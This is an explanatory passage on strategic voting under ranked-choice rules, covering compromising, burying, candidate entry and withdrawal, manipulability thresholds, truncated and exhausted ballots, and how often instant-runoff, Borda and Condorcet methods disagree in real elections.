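Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* distinguishes two basic tactics. Compromising means raising a candidate on the ballot to help them win, and burying means lowering a rival to make them lose.

Compromising is familiar from plurality elections, where people vote for the lesser of two evils. In the 55-voter profile, A wins under plurality with 18 votes to B's 12. If seven of the ten C>B>E>D>A voters put B first instead, B wins by 19 to 18.

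Under instant-runoff, C wins the sincere count, which is bad news for the 18 voters who rank A>D>E>C>B. If four of them put D first, D wins:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Round 2 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 13 | out |
| Round 3 | 14 | 26 | out | 15 | |
| Round 4 | out | 26 | | 29 | |

In the sincere count, D drops out second and nine votes transfer from D to C. The four extra votes keep D ahead of C, so C drops out instead. D then picks up A's votes in the final. With only three extra votes, C and D would tie for last in round 2.

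Compromising cannot defeat a Condorcet winner under a Condorcet method. Voters who prefer D to the Condorcet winner E already rank D above E, so moving D higher doesn't change the result of that contest or any of E's others.

### Burying

D wins the Borda count with 136 points to E's 134. The 12 voters who rank B>E>D>C>A prefer E to D. If two of them vote B>E>C>A>D instead, D loses two points on each of their ballots and finishes with 132, so E wins. If only one of them does, D and E tie.

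Burying also works against E under minimax. If ten of the A>D>E>C>B voters swap E and C, then C beats E by 29 to 26 instead of losing by 36 to 19. This creates a cycle, because E still beats D by 28 to 27 and D still beats C by 43 to 12. D's only defeat is by one vote and E's is by three, so D wins. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny-Young also elect D, because E's win over D is the narrowest in the cycle. Under Black's method nine voters are enough, because it uses Borda scores to settle any cycle. Copeland's method gives a three-way tie between C, D and E.

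Plurality and instant-runoff are immune to burying, because neither counts a voter's lower rankings while the candidate above them is still in the race.

Instant-runoff is open to a different tactic. In what Green-Armytage calls "push-over", voters support a weak candidate so that their favourite will face an easier opponent in the final. In San Francisco in 2020, some of Engardio's supporters could have elected him this way by voting for Nguyen. The tactic is risky because the favourite is eliminated if too many of his supporters switch.

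### Adding and withdrawing candidates

Parties can also gain under Borda by nominating clones, as the ten-voter example showed. If E's party in the 55-voter profile nominates E2, whom every voter ranks just below E, then E gains a point on all 55 ballots and D gains a point on only 27. E then wins by 189 to 163.

Under plurality and instant-runoff, a candidate can sometimes help their supporters by withdrawing. If A withdraws from the instant-runoff election, D starts with 27 first places and beats B in the final by 29 to 26. A's supporters prefer D to C, so they do better if A doesn't run. Under a Condorcet method, a losing candidate's withdrawal never changes the result if there is a Condorcet winner, and a losing candidate's entry can change it only if the new race has a cycle.

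In Green-Armytage's simulations, losing candidates most often had reason to enter under Borda and to leave under plurality. In one set of three-candidate elections, a losing candidate could have got a better result by withdrawing in 9.1% of elections under plurality, 1.5% under instant-runoff and 0.1% under minimax.

### How often a coalition could succeed

The 55-voter profile is no guide to frequency. For that, Green-Armytage used surveys from 1968 to 2008 in which Americans rated politicians on a scale from 0 to 100. He turned the ratings into rankings, treated every possible set of four politicians in a presidential election year as an election, and checked whether a coalition could have changed the winner. The table gives the results:

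| Rule | Any tactic | Compromising alone | Burying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Two-round runoff | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Minimax | 41% | 1% | 27% |
| Plurality | 51% | 51% | 0% |
| Borda | 78% | 40% | 43% |

Instant-runoff resists manipulation far better than minimax, and Borda is the easiest of the five rules to manipulate. Fox and Bruyns also found more opportunities for compromising under Borda than under instant-runoff in American elections.

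All five rules become easier to manipulate as the number of candidates grows. When the field grows from three candidates to six, the share of elections open to manipulation rises from 3% to 22% under instant-runoff and from 55% to 92% under Borda. In a simulation with 99 voters and 30 candidates, a coalition could have changed the instant-runoff winner more than 70% of the time, so the method's resistance to manipulation depends on having few candidates.

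In about 95% of the manipulable elections across the eight rules Green-Armytage tested, the voters who preferred a particular candidate to the winner could change the result simply by all ranking that candidate first and the winner last. Under instant-runoff, this strategy worked in only about two-thirds of manipulable elections, and he suggests that many of the rest need push-over.

### A threshold for each rule

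It was unclear why instant-runoff resists manipulation so well until *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) offered an explanation. The explanation uses the Perturbed Culture model, which the economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1967. In this model, each voter has probability θ of holding one particular ranking (1>2>3 and so on) and otherwise picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Candidate 1 is therefore the strongest, and a higher θ means a larger advantage.

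Each rule has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always change the result if θ is below the threshold and almost never if it is above. Exceptions in both cases become exponentially rarer as voters are added. A low threshold is better because the strongest candidate then needs only a small advantage to be safe.

Durand extended the work in 2026 to the other standard ranked rules:

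| Rule | Threshold with m candidates | Five candidates | Eleven candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Kemeny-Young, Nanson, Baldwin | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Copeland, Black | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

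Copeland's threshold applies from five candidates upwards. With three or four, it depends on how the rule breaks ties.

Most of these thresholds take a few lines to derive. Suppose a coalition wants to elect candidate 2. Its possible members are the voters who prefer 2 to 1, who make up half of the random voters, or (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate.

- **Plurality.** The coalition can give 2 at most (1 − θ)/2 of the vote. Candidate 1 keeps every sincere first place, which is θ + (1 − θ)/m. With five candidates, the coalition succeeds if 0.3(1 − θ) is more than θ, so the threshold is 3/13.
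- **Instant-runoff.** When k candidates remain, candidate 1 has θ + (1 − θ)/k of the vote. None of these voters would join a coalition for a remaining rival, because they rank 1 above all of them. This share is always above the average of 1/k, so candidate 1 is never last and cannot be eliminated, however small θ is.
- **Minimax.** Candidate 2 gets (1 − θ)/2 of the vote against 1, and the coalition cannot raise that. It therefore has to make 1 lose more heavily than this to a third candidate. If every member ranks candidate 3 above 1, then 1 keeps only the voters who prefer 1 to both 2 and 3, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. This is less than (1 − θ)/2 only if θ is below 1/7.
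- **Copeland and Black.** The size of a defeat doesn't matter under these rules, so the coalition only has to bring 1's share against a third candidate below one half. It can do this if θ is below 1/4.
- **Borda.** With five candidates, each coalition member puts 2 first and 1 last, a lead of four points. The random voters who prefer 1 to 2 rank them two places apart on average, and the other voters rank them one place apart. The coalition succeeds if (1 − θ)/2 × 4 is more than (1 − θ)/2 × 2 + θ, which means that θ is below 1/2.

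Kemeny-Young has the same threshold as minimax with three candidates, but it is easier to manipulate with more. The coalition can place several others between candidates 2 and 1 in the final order, and candidate 1's small defeats against them add up.

With θ = 0, all rankings are equally likely and no candidate has an advantage. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) proves that even then, the chance that a coalition can change an instant-runoff result stays below 1 as the electorate grows, while for minimax, plurality and Borda it approaches 1. In Green-Armytage's simulations of this case with 999 voters, a coalition could change the instant-runoff result in 34% of elections with four candidates and 61% with six.

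### Film ratings and real elections

Real voters don't split into one like-minded group and a random remainder, so Durand tested the model on two datasets. One treats films as candidates and Netflix customers' ratings as ballots, with 3 to 11 films and at least 1,000 viewers in each profile. The other comes from 162 American ranked-ballot elections collected by FairVote. Durand broke ties and filled in missing ranks at random, several times, which produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

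Durand found that no coalition could have changed the instant-runoff winner in 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote ones. Nearly all of these had what he calls a Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate who gets an above-average share of first places when the ballots are narrowed to any group of candidates that includes them. Such a candidate, like candidate 1 in the model, appeared in 94.05% of all the Netflix profiles and 96.20% of all the FairVote ones. Instant-runoff's manipulation rate in the Netflix data stayed below 12% regardless of the number of films.

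The other rules came out in nearly the order the model predicts. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze had rates within half a percentage point of one another in both sets of data, as did Kemeny-Young, Nanson and Baldwin. The model predicts that the two-round runoff becomes worse than minimax at nine candidates, and in the Netflix data this happened at seven or eight. FairVote elections were much harder to manipulate than Netflix profiles under most rules, but the order of the rules was almost the same. These results are good evidence for the model, which has no adjustable settings, although it was less accurate for a few rules outside the table above.

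The 10,044 FairVote profiles are variations on 162 elections, so they contain much less evidence than 10,044 separate elections would. Many voters in those elections ranked only some of the candidates, and filling in the rest at random makes the data more like the model. The Netflix ratings are complete, but viewers weren't choosing between rivals for one office. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the wide gap between instant-runoff and Borda, which also appears in Green-Armytage's surveys.

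A Condorcet method can share instant-runoff's threshold of zero. Condorcet-IRV elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. If ten A>D>E>C>B voters bury E under this rule, they create a cycle, and instant-runoff elects C, their fourth choice, instead of E, their third. To elect D, four of them would also have to put D first. Durand notes that several similar combinations are equally resistant. These rules would also have elected Begich in Alaska, but like instant-runoff they can fail monotonicity.

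### Would voters actually do it?

All of these rates count opportunities for manipulation, which a coalition may never form to take. In Alaska, Palin's supporters did not switch to Begich. Large groups of strangers find it hard to coordinate. De Panafieu and colleagues think the rate is best understood as a measure of regret, meaning how often voters would look back and see that they could have got a better result. On that reading a low rate is still useful, because people who regret an honest vote may vote less honestly next time.

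Opponents can also respond by burying. In the Borda example, 28 voters prefer E to D and 27 prefer D to E. If all 55 bury whichever of the two they like less by ranking that candidate last, C wins with 141 points, against 90 for D and 80 for E, even though 43 voters prefer D to C and 36 prefer E to C. This is a more serious problem than one side occasionally winning by burying, because both sides act sensibly and most voters end up worse off. Voters have no reason to bury under instant-runoff or plurality.

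To manipulate an election, voters also need to know something about how others will vote. To study how much, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to act as a single voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one kind of polling information, such as the first-place totals or a table of who beats whom, and chose a ranking to submit. They scored each network by the voter's average gain over sincere voting, as a share of the difference in how much the voter valued their favourite and least favourite candidates.

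The table of who beats whom was the most useful simple poll. In two of the three models of voter preferences, large enough networks could use it to gain under all eight rules tested, and they gained far more under Borda than under the most resistant rules. First-place totals were nearly useless with six candidates, except under plurality. Instant-runoff was hard to exploit with limited information, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain a good deal. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall, and no network learned to gain against either in the third model, which places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map.

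Holliday and colleagues tested only elections with a single strategic voter, whereas Durand, whose results put minimax well behind instant-runoff, studied coalitions, so the two findings don't contradict each other. In a large election one ballot almost never matters and only a coalition can change the result, but one member of a committee can sometimes change it alone. The case for instant-runoff is therefore stronger in a public election, and the case for minimax is stronger in a small committee whose members act separately.

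### Does computational difficulty protect a rule?

Another possible defence is that a successful lie may be too hard to work out. Deciding whether a voter or a coalition can manipulate an instant-runoff election is NP-hard, and so is working out how to manipulate Nanson's method to elect a chosen candidate.

These results concern the hardest cases, with no limit on the number of candidates. With five candidates, a computer can easily check all 120 elimination orders. Even with many candidates, an ordinary election may be an easy case. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tested two quick methods for building a coalition's ballots, adapted from bin packing and job scheduling on several processors. These methods found the best possible manipulation in many elections, so the Borda count had little protection in practice. The networks in Holliday and colleagues' study learned to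 gain by manipulating Nanson's method in two of the three models, although it is hard to manipulate in theory.

Borda is said to have replied to worries about manipulation that his method was "intended for only honest men". To bury a rival under Borda, a voter needs only a rough idea of who the rival is. Manipulating instant-runoff takes more thought, and de Panafieu and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the effort of working out an advantageous ballot can put voters off trying.

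## What happens when voters leave candidates unranked?

Leaving candidates off the ballot takes less thought than burying a rival, and many voters do it with no strategy in mind. In Dublin North at the 1992 Irish general election, half the voters ranked four or fewer of the 12 candidates, and only 8.3% ranked all of them, according to Narodytska and Walsh in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*. Some cities also limit how many candidates voters can rank, to three in Minneapolis and five in New York.

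Every ranked voting rule needs a convention for counting truncated ballots, which leave some candidates unranked, and that convention can decide who wins. A rule would also need one to combine language-model responses that list different answers.

### Three ways to score a short Borda ballot

Suppose a voter ranks k of the m candidates. The Borda count has three common conventions:

- **Zero points.** Ranked candidates get their usual points, from m − 1 downwards, and the rest get nothing.
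- **Averaged points.** Ranked candidates get their usual points, and the rest share the leftover points equally. This is Dummett's version.
- **Modified count.** The last candidate the voter ranks gets 1 point, the one above gets 2, and so on up to k for the first. The rest get nothing. Emerson (2013), in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, traces this version to Borda's own formula.

In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss also describe an "optimistic" convention. If a ballot ranks k of the m candidates, each unranked candidate gets the points for the next place down, m − k − 1. Subtracting that number from every candidate's points on the ballot gives the modified Borda count, so the two methods always elect the same winner.

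The three conventions can elect three different candidates from the same sixteen ballots, for example when seven voters rank only A, four rank only B, and five rank C>B>A.

| Convention | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero points | 14 | 13 | 10 | A |
| Averaged points | 16 | 16.5 | 15.5 | B |
| Modified count | 7 | 9 | 10 | C |

A ballot that ranks only one candidate puts that candidate 2 points ahead of each rival under the first convention, 1.5 under the second and 1 under the third. A has the most ballots of this kind, so A does best under the first convention.

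Sarah Vance's Alaska House race shows the same effect. There were 3,907 voters who ranked only Vance and 1,708 who ranked only Louis Flora. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, Vance wins by 10,343 to 9,336 if unranked candidates get nothing. Flora wins by 11,352 to 11,259.5 with averaged points and by 7,628 to 6,436 under the modified count.

When voters leave candidates unranked, the winner of a Borda count can depend on whether last place earns 0 points or 1, a choice that makes no difference when every ballot is complete. In a two-candidate council race in San Leandro, California, in 2018, Aguilar received 11,902 first-place votes and Thomas received 11,358. With 1 point for first place and 0 for second, Aguilar wins. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for an unranked candidate, Thomas wins by 30,286 to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters than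 Aguilar's left the opponent unranked.

### What a one-name ballot is worth

With five candidates, a full Borda ballot puts the voter's favourite 1 point ahead of the second choice and 4 points ahead of the last. The table compares this with a ballot that ranks only the favourite. It also shows how often a losing candidate's supporters could have elected that candidate by shortening their ballots, and how often voters could have gained by compromising. Both results come from Fox and Bruyns, who recounted their 421 American elections under each convention, with 1 point for last place.

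| Convention | Lead over every rival from a one-name ballot | Shortening ballots works | Compromising works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero points | 4 | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| Averaged points | 2.5 | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Modified count | 1 | never | 20.4% |

If unranked candidates get zero points, the Borda count most rewards ballots that name only one candidate. Such a ballot gives the favourite the largest possible lead over every rival, so a coalition that wants to elect someone can do no better than rank that candidate alone. Working out how to manipulate a Borda election is NP-hard when every ballot is complete, but Narodytska and Walsh point out that it is trivial under this convention. They also cite a historical account in which the French Academy gave up the Borda count partly because its members had learned to shorten their lists. Emerson warns that if every voter names only one candidate, the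 count becomes plurality voting.

If a Borda count gives unranked candidates the average of the remaining points, a ballot naming only one of m candidates puts that candidate m/2 points ahead of every rival. A full ballot gives its first choice the same lead on average, but the lead is smaller over candidates ranked near the top and larger over those ranked near the bottom. Naming only a favorite therefore helps that candidate against a rival the voter would have ranked high, but hurts against one the voter would have ranked low.

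The modified count penalises short ballots. A voter who ranks everyone gives their favourite at least as large a lead over each rival as a voter who ranks only one candidate. The Irish Green Party uses it to elect its chair, and it suits groups that want members to consider every option. Fox and Bruyns object that it gives some voters more influence than others and pushes people to rank candidates they know nothing about. They mention a 2021 mayoral election with as many as 66 candidates, where few voters could have put the lower places in a meaningful order.

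The averaged count also never elects a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. Sharing the leftover points gives the same result as counting the ballot twice at half value, with the unranked candidates in opposite orders, so the averaged count keeps this guarantee from the ordinary Borda count. The modified count can elect such a candidate. In an example from Fox and Bruyns, two voters rank A>B>C, two rank A>C>B, five rank only B and five rank only C. A loses to each rival by 5 votes to 4 but wins the modified count with 8 points to 7 for each of the others. Averaged points look like the safest choice for a public election, where many voters will leave candidates unranked whatever the rules.

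### Pairwise contests with missing names

Condorcet methods usually treat unranked candidates as tied for last. A ballot that ranks only A counts for A against every other candidate and adds no votes to the contests among the others. The Free Software Foundation Europe, for example, uses the Schulze method with this convention.

Among the 16 voters, B beats A 9 to 7, A beats C 7 to 5, and C beats B 5 to 4. C's win is the narrowest in the cycle, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect B. If officials counted only ballots that rank both candidates in a contest, C would beat both A and B 5 to 0 and be the Condorcet winner. That convention is hard to defend, because someone who ranks only A presumably prefers A to B.

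A ballot that ranks only one candidate gives that candidate the same votes in pairwise contests as a full ballot with the same first choice. Leaving a strong rival unranked can still help a voter by creating a cycle. In the 55-voter profile, E is the Condorcet winner and 18 voters rank A>D>E>C>B. If 13 of them rank only A and D, E loses their votes against B, and B beats E by 22 to 20. E still beats D by 28 to 27, and D beats B by 29 to 26. E's win over D has the smallest margin, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze elect D when they measure wins by margins, and the 13 voters prefer D to E.

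The tactic fails if the method measures each win by the winner's votes. B's win over E, with 22 votes, is then the weakest in the cycle, so E is still elected even if all 18 voters stop after D. Shortening a ballot can take votes away from E but can't add any to B. This is a good argument for measuring wins by winning votes rather than margins.

Short ballots may also weaken one of the main arguments for Condorcet methods, that they elect more moderate candidates than instant-runoff does. Earlier simulations supported this argument. They used survey data to place voters on a line from left to right and had each voter rank all four candidates. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* repeated the simulations with more realistic voter behaviour, including short ballots, and the difference between the methods largely disappeared. One likely reason is that a left-wing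 voter who ranks only a left-wing candidate doesn't help the centrist beat the right-wing candidate. The paper also changed other assumptions, such as how voters are spread along the line, so short ballots may not explain the whole change.

### Exhausted ballots

An instant-runoff ballot is called exhausted when it ranks no remaining candidate. In an example with 16 voters, 7 rank A first, 5 rank C first, and 4 rank only B. B is eliminated, B's four ballots are exhausted, and A beats C by 7 to 5, winning with 44% of the ballots cast. If those four voters had ranked C second, C would have won by 9 to 7.

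Under instant-runoff, a voter's lower rankings can't affect their favourite, so someone who ranks only one candidate loses their say only if that candidate is eliminated. Narodytska and Walsh prove that a coalition can never achieve more with short ballots than with full ones, because adding its preferred winner to the end of a short ballot that omits them can't hurt that candidate.

The cost is that the winner may not have a majority of everyone who voted. Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first places. In 95 of them, the winner had less than half of all ballots cast even when only two candidates remained. The problem was more common where a limit on ranks prevented voters from ranking everyone:

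| | Limit prevented a full ranking | Full ranking possible |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 72 | 110 |
| Winner had less than half of all ballots | 57 (79%) | 38 (35%) |
| Winner's average share in those elections | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Lowest winner's share | 24.3% | 42.2% |

The lowest share comes from the 2010 race for District 10 of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, where the winner finished with less than a quarter of the ballots. The limits on how many candidates voters can rank may not explain the whole gap between the columns. They prevent a full ranking only when many candidates run, and a crowded race would exhaust more ballots even without limits. Including elections that ended in the first round would lower both rates.

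Instant-runoff guarantees the winner a majority only of the ballots still in the count, but its supporters often promise a majority without that qualification. Graham-Squire and McCune quote a 2019 FairVote article saying that the method requires winners to earn a majority, with the help of backup choices if necessary, a claim that the data show is overstated.

Graham-Squire and McCune also accept that if enough voters care about only one or two candidates and are indifferent among the rest, no majority exists for any rule to find. This is a fair defence in the 38 elections where voters could have ranked everyone, though a short ballot may also come from fatigue or confusion. It is weaker in the other 57, where the ballot kept some voters from expressing a preference. A separate runoff election would always produce a majority, but only of the people who vote in it.

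### Would full ballots have changed the winner?

In the 2022 Alaska special election, Peltola beat Palin by 5,240 votes after 11,290 Begich ballots were exhausted. Palin would have won if at least 8,266 of those voters, or 73%, had ranked her second and the rest had chosen Peltola. Of the Begich voters who gave a second choice, only 64% chose Palin. If the others had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes.

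*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applied several models of this kind to 110 recent elections in New York, Alaska and Portland, Oregon. Filling in the exhausted ballots seemed likely to change the result in only three. The most important was New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, in which Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes. More than 140,000 ballots were exhausted, and Adams finished with 43% of the ballots cast. When the model filled in each exhausted ballot to resemble full ballots with the same first choice, Garcia usually won. She also usually won when the model kept to New York's limit of five ranks, so that limit was not the reason.

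These models assume that voters who stopped ranking early would have chosen like those who kept going, and nobody can check this assumption. Someone who left both Adams and Garcia off a ballot with room for them may have had no preference between them. The small number of affected elections is still reassuring, since a wrong assumption matters only when the final margin is small compared with the number of exhausted ballots.

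In elections for several seats at once, the share of exhausted ballots overstates how much voting weight is lost. Scottish councils use the single transferable vote, a multi-seat version of instant-runoff in which candidates who reach a quota keep only the votes they need and pass on the surplus at reduced value. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (McCune and Naber, 2026) covers 1,070 of these elections, with nearly 5.5 million ballots. By the final round, 27.9% of ballots were exhausted, but only 7.1% of the total voting weight was lost, because most of those ballots had already helped to elect someone.

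McCune and Naber tested how short ballots affect results by extending each one in proportion to how voters whose ballots began with the same choices had continued. This changed 130 of 3,718 seats, or 3.5%. In an extreme test, they added the strongest loser to every short ballot that had omitted that candidate, and 20% of seats changed. Voters in single-seat elections have more to lose, because an exhausted ballot there has not helped elect anyone.

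### Limits on the number of ranks

A limit on ranks can change the winner even if every voter's preferences stay the same. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, give an example with 500 voters in which A has 134 first places, B 139, C 107 and D 120:

- With one rank, the election is a plurality vote and B wins.
- With two ranks, C drops out, leaving D with 173 votes, A with 172 and B with 155. B drops out next. None of B's ballots lists a remaining candidate, so D wins by one vote.
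- With three ranks, the count is the same until B drops out. Then 137 ballots that rank B>C>A go to A, who beats D by 309 to 191.

Shortening real ballots usually leaves the instant-runoff winner unchanged. Dickerson and colleagues took 1,171 elections in which voters could rank everyone, cut the ballots to various lengths and recounted them by instant-runoff. The winner was the same as with uncut ballots in 76.1% of elections when ballots were cut to one rank, 89.7% with two, 96.8% with three and 99.7% with five. Most of the data came from Scottish multi-seat elections, which the study counted as if they had one seat. Among the 132 single-seat elections, only three had a different winner at any limit above one rank.

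A limit of three therefore rarely changes the winner, but it makes a majority of all ballots harder to reach. The study also assumes that voters would list the same candidates in the same order under a limit. Some might instead use one of their three places on a candidate with a better chance of winning, which brings back the compromising that instant-runoff is supposed to reduce. The limits seem to have little purpose beyond simplifying the ballot. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) quotes Marc Kilgour and colleagues, who think the choice of limit "seems arbitrary and perhaps simply a matter of convenience for officials".

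Some places require voters to rank a minimum number of candidates. Tasmania makes voters rank at least three when four or more are running, to prevent certain kinds of strategic voting. New South Wales requires voters in local elections to rank at least half as many candidates as there are seats. McCune and Naber found that 20.9% of ballots were exhausted in New South Wales, compared with 27.9% in Scotland, but the loss of voting weight was nearly the same, at 6.6% and 7.1%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the minimum may not explain the gap in exhausted ballots.

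## How often do the rules pick different winners in real elections?

Changing the counting rule rarely changes the winner of a public election, and cutting ballots short rarely changes the winner either. Nearly all the evidence comes from instant-runoff elections, because few governments use any other ranked rule.

### Where each rule is in use

Nauru elects its parliament with reciprocal-rank points, and Fox and Bruyns mention two other countries that use a form of the Borda count. In Kiribati, members of parliament rank four of their colleagues, and the four with the most points become the candidates for president. Voters then choose among them in a national plurality vote. Slovenia uses the Borda count to fill the two parliamentary seats that represent its Italian and Hungarian minorities.

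Australia uses instant-runoff to elect its House of Representatives, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. In the United States, 51 cities, counties and states have ranked voting, up from 10 cities in 2016, according to FairVote figures reported in *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row* (Oberstaedt and Buskey, 2026).

Alaskans adopted instant-runoff in 2020 and have since voted twice on repealing it. The first repeal failed by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230 (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024). The second, in November 2026, failed by a much wider margin. The Division of Elections' unofficial count of 13 November had 53.52% against repeal and 46.48% for (Percival, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, 2026). The state certified the election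 on 23 November. The 2026 measure would also have brought back party primaries and repealed rules on disclosing political donations, so the vote wasn't only about how to count ballots.

Condorcet methods have almost no public use apart from Silla's referendums. Private organisations such as Debian use them, as do thousands of people who run polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website.

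### How often instant-runoff fails

Graham-Squire and McCune also used the 182 American elections from their study of exhausted ballots to measure how often instant-runoff goes wrong in other ways. The elections were held between 2004 and 2022, each filled a single seat, and most were for city offices. Their programs recounted each election after removing losing candidates or changing some ballots, and checked whether the winner changed.

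| Failure | Where it happened | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | Burlington 2009, Alaska 2022 | 1.1% |
| Removing losing candidates would have changed the winner | The same two and Minneapolis 2021 | 1.6% |
| The winner would have lost with more support | The same three | 1.6% |
| A loser would have won with less support | San Francisco 2020, Minneapolis 2021 | 1.1% |
| Voters would have gained by shortening their ballots or staying home | Alaska 2022 | 0.5% |
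| Voters would have gained by compromising | Seven elections | 3.8% |

Only eight of the 182 elections had any of these failures, and in four of the eight the only one was a compromise failure. (The text of the study counts six compromise failures, but it lists seven, which matches the 3.8%.)

A compromise failure can occur even when the Condorcet winner is elected. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the last three candidates were Shawn Bunney with 118,690 votes, Pat McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with 77,417. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy beat Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. If 15,000 of the voters who ranked Bunney > Goings > McCarthy had put Goings first, McCarthy would have been eliminated and Goings would have won. But McCarthy was the Condorcet winner, so by that standard electing Goings would have been a worse result.

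A switch to Goings by Bunney's supporters would also have been very hard to organise. They would have had to realise that their candidate, who was in first place, was going to lose the final. If fewer than 14,792 of them had switched, Goings would still have finished third. If more than 26,482 had switched, Bunney would have finished third, and McCarthy would have beaten Goings.

The rates in the table are higher than they would be for all ranked elections, because Graham-Squire and McCune left out every election in which a candidate had a majority of first places. None of these failures can happen in such an election. Removing a losing candidate, moving the leader up or moving a loser down never takes a first place away from the leader. Voters who want to replace the leader have already put somebody else first, so the leader keeps a majority whatever they do. Graham-Squire and McCune think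 there were at least 100 such elections, and adding 100 would lower the rate of Condorcet failures from 1.1% to 0.7%.

The study may also have missed some monotonicity failures, because nobody has a complete test for them when voters leave candidates unranked. Its Condorcet failure rate is uncertain because it rests on only two failures in 181 elections (excluding the Minneapolis election that had no Condorcet winner), which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%.

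### How often there is a Condorcet winner

Public elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić looked for one in four sets of ballots:

| Ballots | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
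| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The American set includes 28 votes for officers of the American Psychological Association. The online poll averages cover only polls that had a Condorcet winner.

Todd and Volić don't look into why the polls do so much worse, but the polls' small size is probably a large part of the reason. A single tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two options, ten voters tie about 25% of the time and 5,000 voters tie about 1% of the time.

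Small groups also produce accidental majorities. Suppose 55% of a large population prefers X to Y. If 33 people drawn from it at random vote, Y will win more than a quarter of the time, but with 5,000 voters Y would almost never win. Cycles become more likely when chance can decide several close contests.

The number of options matters too. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate would have no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three candidates and 45% of the time with nine. The rates in public elections are far lower, presumably because parties and issues make voters' rankings resemble one another. Rankings may be much less alike in a poll about where to eat or what to name a project.

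The poll data are public, so someone could test these explanations by sorting the polls by size. Condorcet methods can disagree with each other only when there is no Condorcet winner, which happened in about one poll in four but only one American election in 269. A club or committee therefore has much more reason than a city to care which Condorcet method it adopts.

### How often the Borda count elects someone else

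Borda disagrees with instant-runoff more often than Condorcet methods do. Fox and Bruyns recounted their 421 American elections with five versions of the Borda count: the zero-point, averaged and modified counts, and two that give extra weight to the top places and use averaged points for unranked candidates.

| Version | Points with six candidates | Missed the Condorcet winner | Differed from instant-runoff |
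|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling points | 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Widening gaps | 16, 11, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Averaged points | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Zero points | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Modified count | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.5% | 6.2% |

Fox and Bruyns don't give the last column, but it follows from their results if Burlington and Alaska are the only elections in the set where instant-runoff didn't elect the Condorcet winner. All five versions elect the Condorcet winner in those two, so they differ from instant-runoff there. All five also elect Arab in Minneapolis, and all but the modified count elect Resnick in Oakland.

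Fox and Bruyns compare their rates with the 1.1% that Graham-Squire and McCune found for instant-runoff, but warn that the data differ. The difference favours Borda because more than half of the 421 elections had a majority winner, whom instant-runoff always elects. On the same assumption about Burlington and Alaska, instant-runoff's failure rate in this larger set would be about 0.5%.

The five versions of the Borda count elect the same candidate in 384 of the 421 elections, or 91%. In the other 9%, the winner depends on the version, so a city that adopted the Borda count would still have to choose a version.

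The 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president shows how the disagreements arise. Richards led Crowley by 192 first places out of 195,096 ballots and would have won head to head by 92,222 to 91,153, but all five Borda versions elect Crowley. The third candidate, Van Bramer, had the same effect as C in the 55-voter profile. Voters ranked him between the other two on 15,573 ballots that favoured Crowley and 13,493 that favoured Richards.

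### Do Condorcet methods elect more moderate winners?

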